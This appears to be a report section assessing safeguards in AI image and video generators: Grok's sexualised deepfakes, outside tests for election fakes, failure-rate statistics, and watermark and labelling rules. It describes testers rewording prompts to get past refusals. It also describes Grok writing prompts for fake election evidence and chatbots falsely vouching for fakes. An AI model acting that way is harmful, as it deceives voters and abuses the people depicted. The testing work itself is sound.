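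The reporters did not test the most serious requests, such as those for full nudity or explicit sex. Their results still cast doubt on xAI's account to the Privacy Commissioner. The company said that on 14 January it extended its protections against sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people from @Grok to the chatbot's private versions, for all users. Two weeks later, the chatbot was still complying with two-thirds of the reporters' requests.

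By June xAI had told the Commissioner that it had also stopped non-paying users from making images in the image and video section of standalone Grok, limited what they could make in its chat, and improved its detection of requests to remove clothing. The Commissioner welcomed these steps but concluded that X and xAI had not shown that their safeguards worked. The companies declined to suspend Grok Imagine while they gathered evidence that they did.

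### Violent and extremist images

No one measured violent pictures from Grok on the same scale. The large studies classified images by clothing or sexual content, so a picture of a fully dressed woman with injuries would not have appeared in their results.

The evidence on violence therefore consists of examples. Bouchaud found Nazi symbols and images of executions by the Islamic State group, and judged Grok's prompt filter inadequate because the requests were so blunt. Indicator describes sexualised edits of a dead woman's body and of a Holocaust survivor's photo, and requests for scenes suggesting physical assault. Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women* notes that *Futurism* also found violent images of real women. These cases show that the filters let such material through, but not how often.

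Sexual abuse also overlaps with other degrading abuse that a nudity filter would miss. In CIR's sample, about a third of the requests about men were not explicitly sexual. Many were meant to make men look ridiculous or turn them into ethnic caricatures.

### Why abuse on rival products was less visible

Reuters gave identical or near-identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about consent. Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was monitoring how people used its products. Google's parent company did not reply.

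CIR says abuse is less visible on rival products because they have basic safeguards, though abuse in private chats is also harder to see. The Reuters test suggests that visibility wasn't the only difference, because reporters got different answers to the same requests. The @Grok account's replies also remained public after 8 January, yet the share showing people in minimal attire fell sharply. A change in visibility can't explain that fall, although the limit to paying users might explain part of it.

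Publicity probably explains much of the scale. The number of images rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, and Grok's filters are unlikely to have weakened that much in that time. Weak safeguards let the requests succeed, and each public reply showed other users that a request worked and gave them wording to copy. A reply could also humiliate people in the threads where they had posted their photos. Grok's reputation may even have reduced abuse on rival products by attracting people who would otherwise have tried them.

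In Oh's comparison, @Grok posted about 6,700 undressing images an hour, while the five leading dedicated deepfake sites averaged 79. Her figures leave out pictures that people make in undressing apps and never post.

The reporters made plain requests, so they tested whether the rival products would refuse them, not whether the products could withstand attempts to get around their safeguards. In June 2026, researchers at a British AI security start-up still obtained forbidden sexual and violent images from ChatGPT, according to a BBC report summarised in The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against that type of prompt. The finding shows that the filters could fail, but it doesn't include a failure rate to compare with Grok's 45 out of 55.

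## Tests with false news and election images

A filter can usually identify nudity from the picture alone, but false news is harder to filter because the falsehood is often in the accompanying claim. An image of ballots in a dumpster could illustrate a novel, but it becomes disinformation when someone posts it as proof of fraud in a particular county. Outside testers therefore pick a false claim or a damaging scene, ask a generator to illustrate it, and count how often the result could fool people.

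### The 2024 election test

In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election through four generators: Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half the prompts asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as Trump in a jail cell, and half asked for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers tried each prompt as written and then reworded it to get past the safeguards. They counted a failure if either version produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three assessors found realistic and misleading.

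The generators failed in 41% of the 160 runs. The DreamStudio figure for candidates in this table is calculated from its other two.

| Generator | Trump or Biden | Voting | All 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every picture of a candidate but allowed most of the voting scenes. A filter can check for a candidate's name or face, but it has nothing so definite to check for in a scene of an anonymous man beside a ballot box. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images from the plain prompts and failed only when testers reworded them.

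DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but it failed the test much less often than Midjourney because the assessors judged many of its pictures unrealistic. The test therefore measured image quality as well as safeguards, so a generator with unchanged safeguards would have failed more often as its pictures improved. The companies have since replaced all of these models.

### Public figures and false claims in late 2025

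In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. It checked only whether each generator would depict the person. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok refused none of the 15, while Meta AI refused only the singer Taylor Swift. Both got the face wrong in their images of Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York. ChatGPT depicted about half of the people, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Gemini had been one of the strictest until Google updated its image generator that month, after which it allowed images of Biden, Trump and Musk. Sora showed only people who had registered their likeness with the app.

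Sora made false news despite its strict rule about real people. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and sells safety services to AI developers. On 14 October, two analysts took the 20 most recent entries in NewsGuard's database of false claims, leaving out six about named officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. When Sora blocked a request, they reworded it up to twice.

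Sora made videos advancing 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. It refused nine claims at first, but made videos for five of those after the prompts were reworded. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. Sora made videos for all five claims, including three about fraud in Moldova's election, that came from Russian influence operations.

The four claims that Sora never illustrated have no obvious common feature. Two were about medicine, one about the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters and one about an attack on a British synagogue. Sora blocked requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. On 10 October one request produced a video of a man who looked like him, but the same request failed from several accounts on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have closed the gap.

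NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro on 30 false claims within two weeks of its launch on 20 November 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that it illustrated all of them on the first attempt. There were five claims each about health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and Russian influence operations. Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and Google had no stated rule against depicting them. Midjourney had blocked all requests for images of Biden and Trump before the 2024 election, as NewsGuard confirmed in an August 2024 audit.

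For three claims, Nano Banana Pro added details that made the fake images more convincing. When asked for an MSNBC broadcast of a false story, it included one of the channel's real presenters. It also added the name of a restaurant chain's head to a fake social media post by her, although her name was not in the prompt. Google asked NewsGuard for the images but did not comment on them.

### What 20 or 30 prompts can show

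Sora's 16 failures out of 20 do not mean that its true failure rate on such claims was exactly 80%. Another 20 claims might have produced 14 failures or 18. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, has these ends for a failure share p in n tests:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Sora failed 16 of 20 tests, so p is 0.8 and n is 20, which gives 0.752 ± 0.168, or 58% to 92%. When a model fails every test, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). Nano Banana Pro failed all 30 of its tests, so its lower end is 30/33.84, or 89%. If its true failure rate were 89%, it would fail 30 out of 30 tests about 3% of the time.

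| Generator and test | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, 2024 | 11 of 40 | 28% | 16–43% |
| Midjourney, 2024 | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Sora 2, first attempt | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Sora 2, up to three attempts | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Nano Banana Pro, first attempt | 30 of 30 | 100% | 89–100% |

These samples are large enough to show that Midjourney did worse than ChatGPT Plus in 2024, but not that DreamStudio (35%) did worse than ChatGPT Plus (28%). On first attempts, the intervals for Sora and Nano Banana Pro do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Differences between the tests might explain some of it, though. NewsGuard asked Nano Banana Pro for still images of claims that a picture could plausibly support, whereas it asked Sora for videos of the latest claims.

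The intervals account only for sampling error, treating the claims NewsGuard tested as if they were a random sample from a larger pool. NewsGuard used adversarial prompts, as OpenAI did in its own tests, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

### Election myths in words and in pictures

The Brennan Center ran a broader study between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its seven authors, described it to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. In the first part, the researchers posed as people who believed election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbots disputed every theory, even when pressed, often while praising the user's patriotism. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

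The researchers then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most declined, but Grok wrote them, noting that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. When the researchers tried again later, Grok left out the remark but still wrote the prompts.

Every generator the researchers tested then produced convincing fakes. Ahmed's examples include an invented raid on a voter registration drive and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden said that the tools often added government seals or real officials without being asked, as Nano Banana Pro had added the presenter. Norden's estimate that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items is too vague to compare with NewsGuard's percentages.

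The study's most useful finding is that ChatGPT would write that mail ballots are secure and then draw someone tampering with them. A likely reason is that answering a question about fraud requires the model to judge whether a claim is true, whereas a request for a picture only describes a scene, such as a man with a box and some envelopes.

Some refusals were only partial. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. Ahmed objects that such a change is easy to reverse. ChatGPT's slower version offered to make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark labeling it fictional and refused to remove the mark, but its faster version removed it on request.

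Another test that summer, by the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, ranked the companies differently. *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* (Zahn, 2026) describes the experiment. CORRECTIV warned that other prompts, or graphics imitating other news outlets, could give different results.

### The October rerun and OpenAI's newest generators

When Ahmed and Doyle repeated the image tests in October 2026, only OpenAI had improved. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Its faster version drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon, and its slower version refused to make it.

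OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms that the change was deliberate. In an update on 20 October, the company said it now produces illustrations when users request pictures of election interference or pictures that might discourage voting. This reduces the risk that viewers mistake an imagined scene for evidence.

Two other products had become more useful for making fakes. Gemini had put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring but no longer did. Meta AI made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

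The evidence for ChatGPT's improvement is good, because the testers saw the new behaviour consistently and OpenAI announced the rule behind it. The evidence against Meta AI is weaker, because it concerns one document and a generator can refuse a request one day and accept it another without any change in policy. Gemini's missing watermark makes a fake easier to pass off as real, but it doesn't mean that Gemini had become more likely to make one. Neither example gives much support to the claim in Ahmed and Doyle's title that major models are "more willing than ever" to create fake election images.

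That same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator produced images advancing false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. The reliability of that figure depends on the number of prompts tested. Eight failures in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%, and 80 in 100 would give 71% to 87%. Sora had the same rate a year earlier, but the subjects were different, so the match is not evidence that nothing had changed.

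NewsGuard's and the Brennan Center's findings about OpenAI seem to conflict but may both be right, because the Brennan Center asked for scenes of election fraud and NewsGuard asked for embarrassing pictures of candidates. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers interference and discouraging people from voting, and a disparaging picture of a candidate need not involve either. In CCDH's 2024 test, ChatGPT blocked every picture of a candidate but let through more than half of the voting scenes. By October 2026 it seems to have been weaker on candidates than on voting scenes. OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to allow images of most public figures probably explains the change for candidates.

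In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. Such fakes depend on legible text, which Norden said might have given a fake away a couple of years earlier but had become "super convincing".

Imitations of news outlets appear in most of these tests: the broadcasts from Sora and Nano Banana Pro, CORRECTIV's graphics and now front pages. These fakes use an outlet's reputation to support claims that would look doubtful in an anonymous post. When NewsGuard tested Sora 2 and Nano Banana Pro, neither had a stated guardrail against depicting companies and brands, so Sora gave newspapers less protection than it gave politicians.

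### Why developers report much lower failure rates

In September 2026 OpenAI estimated that Images 2.5 would show users an unsafe picture for about 1% of hostile prompts. Its results imply a rate of about 0.4% for political prompts alone. NewsGuard tested an OpenAI image generator in October. If that was Images 2.5, which was the company's newest at the time, NewsGuard's rate for political pictures was about 200 times the rate implied by OpenAI's results.

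Most of the difference probably comes from what each side counts. NewsGuard counts any convincing picture that advances a false claim, while OpenAI counts only pictures that break its policy and reach the user. If a tester asks for pictures of 100 false claims and gets 80, and the company's rules forbid only one of the 80, the tester will report a failure rate of 80% and the company will report 1% from the same test.

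A company can also prohibit certain uses of an image or video while still allowing its tool to make it. When NewsGuard asked about the Sora videos, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to usage policies that prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. A user breaks such a rule by presenting the video as real, after Sora has made it. Google's policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes made "in order to deceive", but a filter that inspects an image has little evidence of the user's intention.

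Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a picture breaks the rules. CCDH accused all four generators in its 2024 test of failing to enforce their policies against misleading content. In the same report, it said the misleading voting images did not appear to violate those policies, yet it quoted an OpenAI rule against pictures of "politicians, ballot-boxes, protests" that might influence the political process. CCDH's 59% failure rate for voting scenes is therefore a poor measure of how well the filters enforced the rules.

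The choice of prompts also widens the gap. OpenAI's overall rate includes sexual requests, which its filters nearly always block, while NewsGuard tests only false claims. NewsGuard's analysts also got three attempts at each claim with Sora. But even on the first attempt, Sora produced videos for 55% of the claims, while in OpenAI's own tests the Sora 2 filters caught 95.5% of forbidden political persuasion. OpenAI may not have counted a video of an official tearing up ballots as persuasion, because it spreads a false story without urging anyone to vote for a particular party.

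A rule against all false pictures would be hard to enforce. The filter would need current information about world events, and the claims in the Sora test had started to spread less than three weeks earlier. It would also have to distinguish false pictures from invented ones that nobody presents as fact. Still, a low rate of policy breaches offers voters little reassurance, because a picture can mislead them without breaking a company's rules.

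### Satire, free expression and labels

AI companies have reasons to allow some fake images and videos of politicians. Much political humour shows real people in situations that never happened. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Trump mocked Democratic leaders with an AI video in autumn 2025 and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, replied with videos of a cartoonish Vance. Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, used AI in an advertisement to show himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. A ban on depicting politicians would have blocked all of these, and a ban on falsehood would require companies to judge political claims.

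The usual alternative to refusing a request is to make the picture and label it, which keeps satire available and lets viewers know the picture is AI-generated. OpenAI marks its pictures and has previewed a public tool for checking whether a picture came from its products, though it concedes that such tools won't fully solve election deception.

Critics reply that many viewers overlook the label. In October 2025, three Sora videos that people cited as proof that police had pepper-sprayed antifascist protesters drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Many users appeared to believe the videos despite Sora's visible watermark, according to Rubinson and Chomnalez. Nobody surveyed those viewers, so the number who were fooled is unknown. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor who used to work in content moderation, objected to Cuomo's advertisement for a different reason.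 Though it was not meant to deceive anyone, she thought it normalized a technique that would be "really bad when used in malicious ways".

The Brennan Center's results also weaken the argument that companies cannot judge political claims, since the companies' chatbots already do so when they tell users that the voting machines were not rigged. Norden pointed out that election conspiracy theories repeat the same few themes from one election to the next, so a company could write rules for those themes without checking every new rumour. Those rules would not help with a new story about a candidate.

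OpenAI's cartoons are a better compromise than a refusal or a label alone. A fake picture of ballot fraud does harm mostly because people take it for a photograph, and a cartoon can make the same satirical point without being mistaken for evidence. Cartoons don't work for parody that has to look real, such as a spoof news broadcast. Ahmed still thinks an outright refusal is sometimes best, and OpenAI says its rules against election interference apply to cartoons too.

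Politics may have influenced the companies as much as principle did. Norden believes the changed political climate has let them "off the hook". He also noted that he could find no recent reporting on the Munich accord. Columbia Journalism Review argues that politicians who openly use AI video make it easier for companies to justify dropping protections.

### What the pictures do to voters

Before the 2024 US election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites a survey in eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. The fakes that circulated included pictures of Trump embracing the former health official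 Anthony Fauci, posing with Black supporters and being arrested (Atlantic Council, 2024).

Columbia Journalism Review concluded that deepfakes did not play a large role in the 2024 US election. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives two reasons. Many of the misleading videos and pictures that spread were "cheap fakes", real material edited deceptively without AI. Prominent people also didn't need fabricated pictures to mislead voters. Trump repeatedly said that immigrants were entering the country illegally to vote, a claim that even perfect guardrails on image generators would not have affected. By October, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

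The 2024 elections are a weak guide to later ones, because the generators were worse then and fewer people used them. In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up". During the 2025 elections, Utah's lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false results that someone had posted before the polls closed.

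By the 2026 midterms, many of the fakes came from the campaigns themselves. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material, and most did not disclose it to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, attributes the vast majority of such ads to Republican campaigns, which showed their Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, gives examples that include defaced Bibles and upscale dinners.

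The spending shows that campaigns expect such advertisements to work, or at least not to hurt their own side. Political strategists told reporters that the advertisements appeared effective, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, but strategists have an interest in believing so. The same article cites a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that such misinformation affects their opinions. A video that changes someone's opinion may not change their vote, especially if they also see rival advertisements and already support a party.

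To measure an effect on votes, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see a particular fake, which is hard when a fake has spread so widely that few people have missed it. They would also have to separate the effect of the picture from that of the claim, which many voters will have heard anyway. Failure rates of 80% or 100% show that people can easily get convincing false pictures from these products, but they don't measure how many votes those pictures change.

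## Labels and watermarks on generated media

Companies that let users make realistic pictures of people and events usually promise to mark the results. A mark helps viewers only if the company whose tool made the picture adds it and the platform showing the picture, often run by a different company, detects the mark and displays a label.

### Logos, signed records and hidden signals

A visible mark is a logo or a line of text on the picture itself. Sora's mark, its name and a small logo, moved around the frame throughout the video. ChatGPT adds a visible mark to an image if the user asks for one, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*.

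Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The generator writes a record, which C2PA calls Content Credentials, identifying the tool and marking the picture as AI-made. It then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. When software later opens the file, it checks the signature against the maker's public certificate and recalculates the hash. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record since signing. A valid signature proves which company issued the record, but a file without one could be a real photo or a fake.

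Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network, the encoder, makes changes to the finished picture that are too faint for people to see. A second network, the decoder, scores pictures for signs of those changes, and a score above a set threshold counts as a detection. The watermark can also carry a short message. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

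| Mark | Who writes it | Who can read it | After cropping | After a screenshot | After re-uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | The maker | Anyone who recognises it | May be cut off | Remains | Remains |
| C2PA record | The maker, then any editing program that supports C2PA | Anyone with free software | Invalid or missing, unless the program adds a new entry | Lost | Often lost |
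| Hidden signal | The maker | Anyone with access to the matching decoder | Usually survives a light crop | Usually survives | Usually survives, unless compression is heavy |

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 common ways, including changes to colour, quality and geometry. The decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of the altered pictures, and in 99.72% when every change was at its most severe setting. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures, or about 1,000 in every million a platform checked.

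Google chose which changes to test SynthID against, and images can be altered more heavily in actual use. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that SynthID failed to flag a photo of a screen showing a Google-generated image (EBU, 2026).

Meta uses its own hidden signal, Content Seal, and previewed a public checker for it in July 2026. Reuters made 40 images with Meta's generator, and the checker recognised them all. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, the checker missed 55%, according to the story carried by GDN Online. With 40 images, the true miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 69%. Meta said on its website that the checker could identify cropped images, but told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop might destroy the signal.

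OpenAI began adding SynthID, a hidden signal, to its images in May 2026, alongside the C2PA records it had used since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the two compensate for each other's weaknesses, because C2PA records hold more detail and SynthID lasts longer. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. Google also lists Apple, Nvidia, the voice company ElevenLabs and the Korean firm Kakao as partners (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). A shared signal is more useful than a private one because a platform needs only one decoder to recognise pictures from several companies.

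### One Sora video, from maker to viewer

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms using their default settings. The *Post*'s *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) and other tests from that period show how a label could disappear before a video reached viewers.

The Sora app added a moving logo, a C2PA record and a hidden signal to the videos it made, but the version for software developers added neither the logo nor the record. Subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could download some videos without the logo.

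The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's own download button kept the record, but another ordinary way of saving the same video removed it.

All eight platforms stripped the record from the *Post*'s video at upload. A platform can read a record before discarding it and show its own label, but only YouTube did so. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that some platforms use C2PA data internally without showing it to users.

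YouTube's label was easy to miss. It appeared in the video's description, which viewers had to open, and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. The label was also on YouTube's page rather than in the video itself, so a copy posted to another platform would lose it. The copy would still have Sora's logo, unless the maker had downloaded a version without it, and would probably still have the hidden signal. But OpenAI did not share its detector for that signal, so neither the other platform nor its users could check for it.

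If the automatic label fails, viewers depend on the person who posted the video to label it as AI-generated. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated his cabinet. More than 3 million people viewed it within days. Even creators who are willing to label their work may do so too late. A web developer in the Philippines made a fake photo with Google's Nano Banana "for fun" and added the words "AI generated" only after he saw how widely people were sharing it. The image drew over a million views, according to an AFP story published by RNZ (2025). Google was already putting SynthID, a hidden watermark, in all its generated images, but it only helps people who check for it.

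OpenAI has closed Sora, but people can still share the videos they made with it. OpenAI's public checking tool cannot check these videos because it supports images, audio files and PDFs but not video (OpenAI).

### Audits of the platforms' labels

The *Post* tested only one video. Indicator ran a larger audit that autumn, publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

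Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67% of the files.

| Company | What it promised | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | In 2024, to help people recognise photorealistic AI content and to use C2PA to label images | Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March 2026 |
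| Google, for YouTube | In 2024, to help people understand how content was made and changed | YouTube labelled about half of the files in March 2026 |
| TikTok | In 2024, to use C2PA to label AI video | TikTok labelled about a third of the files in March 2026 |
| X | Nothing under C2PA, which it left after Elon Musk bought it | X stripped the record from the *Post*'s video and showed no label |
| OpenAI | In 2025, to add C2PA records to all Sora videos | The *Post* found a record on its video, but the developers' version of Sora added none |

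Much of the failure occurs because companies write the same information in different places and platforms don't look in all of them. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from the body that sets metadata standards for news organisations, traces the results of the March audit to these mismatches. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record but used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in an ordinary metadata field, without a C2PA record. LinkedIn read C2PA but not that field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read the field and OpenAI's records but not Google's. Both platforms therefore recognised content from two of the three companies, which would explain why each scored 67%.

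Instagram appeared to check the ordinary metadata field but not C2PA, although Meta sits on the C2PA coalition's steering committee. It also failed to label some images from Meta's own generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, which suggests that the technology is ready, at least for files uploaded with their metadata intact.

These were fairly easy tests, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark. In 2025, AI Forensics instead looked at AI pictures that users would find by searching the platforms. About half of those on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, three of 13 did (23%), which is weak evidence because the sample is so small. AI Forensics also found that many creators' disclosures on TikTok were buried in long lists of hashtags.

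### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People who see no label on a video often ask a chatbot whether it is real. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test with 20 Sora videos that advanced false claims. The analysts showed each video to three chatbots, with and without its visible watermark, and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which produced 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it gave the user no information.

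| Chatbot | Failed without the visible mark | Failed with the visible mark | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The visible mark made a large difference, but Grok attributed one marked video to "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist. ChatGPT and Gemini said news sources supported or confirmed an invented arrest of a six-year-old by immigration officers. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. If so, ChatGPT should have told users, but it did in only one of the 40 answers.

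ChatGPT had no tool for reading the hidden signal in Sora's videos, and Gemini could check only for Google's, so these results do not show that hidden signals failed. In five further tests, Gemini recognised every image from Google's Nano Banana Pro after the analysts removed the visible mark.

The Brennan Center found the same weakness in still images. Its researchers generated fake evidence of election fraud, then gave the images back to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that some chatbots attributed the fakes to real photographers.

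The researchers retested the chatbots after California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The law requires makers of AI image generators to put hidden labels in the images they produce. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots did not look for these labels. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It read the metadata, did better than before, and told users that a missing label does not show whether an image is AI-generated.

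Dedicated checkers are a better choice, but their negative results are easy to misread. In October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can upload an image or video. The site recognises only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). When Novak uploaded a fake made with Grok, the site correctly reported no SynthID watermark and warned that the image might have been made by a company that does not use SynthID. A hurried user could still conclude that the picture was real.

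Some detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a deliberate mark, so they can be used on pictures from any generator. But *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) found that five leading tools labelled authentic images as AI-generated 13% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. A politician could cite such a false positive to dismiss a genuine but damaging photo.

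### The California and EU labelling rules

California's law covers makers whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out three main duties that began on 2 August 2026. Makers must embed a durable hidden disclosure that identifies the system, its version and the date. They must also offer users an optional visible mark and provide a free public tool for detecting their own output. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day.

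The visible mark is optional for the user, so someone who intends to deceive can leave it off. That may be why Gemini could still omit its visible mark that October. The hidden disclosure must follow widely accepted industry standards, but Norden points out that nothing requires one company's tool to read another's marks.

From 1 January 2027, the largest platforms must detect embedded provenance data and show it clearly to users, which addresses the failure Indicator measured. Makers of cameras and recorders will have to support similar disclosures from 2028. State legislators were considering amendments in August that would remove the million-user threshold and the visible option, according to Morgan Lewis.

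The EU's AI Act requires providers, who make generators, to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use generators professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Indicator reports that providers had until 2 December to make their output detectable.

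Under the Commission's voluntary code, providers are to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Someone who posts a deepfake privately for fun is not a deployer under the Act and so has no duty to label it.

Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026, the first month of the new rules, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that they believed the California law covered. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator, though some of the tools were still previews.

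### Whether a label can replace a refusal

A label can substitute for a refusal when the harm depends on viewers believing something false. Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, whose research the *Post* cites, found that labels did inform people that content was fake. The cartoon style of OpenAI's election fraud images also shows viewers that they aren't real, and it survives cropping, screenshots and uploads better than any of the marks do.

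For this to work with realistic pictures, the label has to reach most viewers. Partial labelling also makes the fakes a platform misses more convincing. Suppose one picture in five in a feed is AI-made and the platform never labels a real one. If it labels 67% of the AI pictures, as LinkedIn did in the audit, an unlabelled picture has about an 8% chance of being AI-made. At Instagram's 14%, the chance is about 18%, barely below the 20% for pictures in general. Users of the platform that labels more therefore have good reason to trust unlabelled pictures, including the fakes it misses. Those fakes are likely to include the most harmful ones, since people who set out to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks.

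Labels are also a poor defence against fraud. A criminal who imitates a relative in a video call or private message does not need to post the fake publicly, and the victim may have only minutes to decide.

Sexual images of a real person do harm even when viewers know they are fake. A label might reassure an employer that the woman in a picture never posed for it, but the picture would still exist without her consent. The Grok scandal is strong evidence of this, because the abuse spread even though few viewers can have doubted that AI had made pictures posted by an account named after a chatbot. In the many countries that ban AI-generated sexual images of children, a label is no defence.

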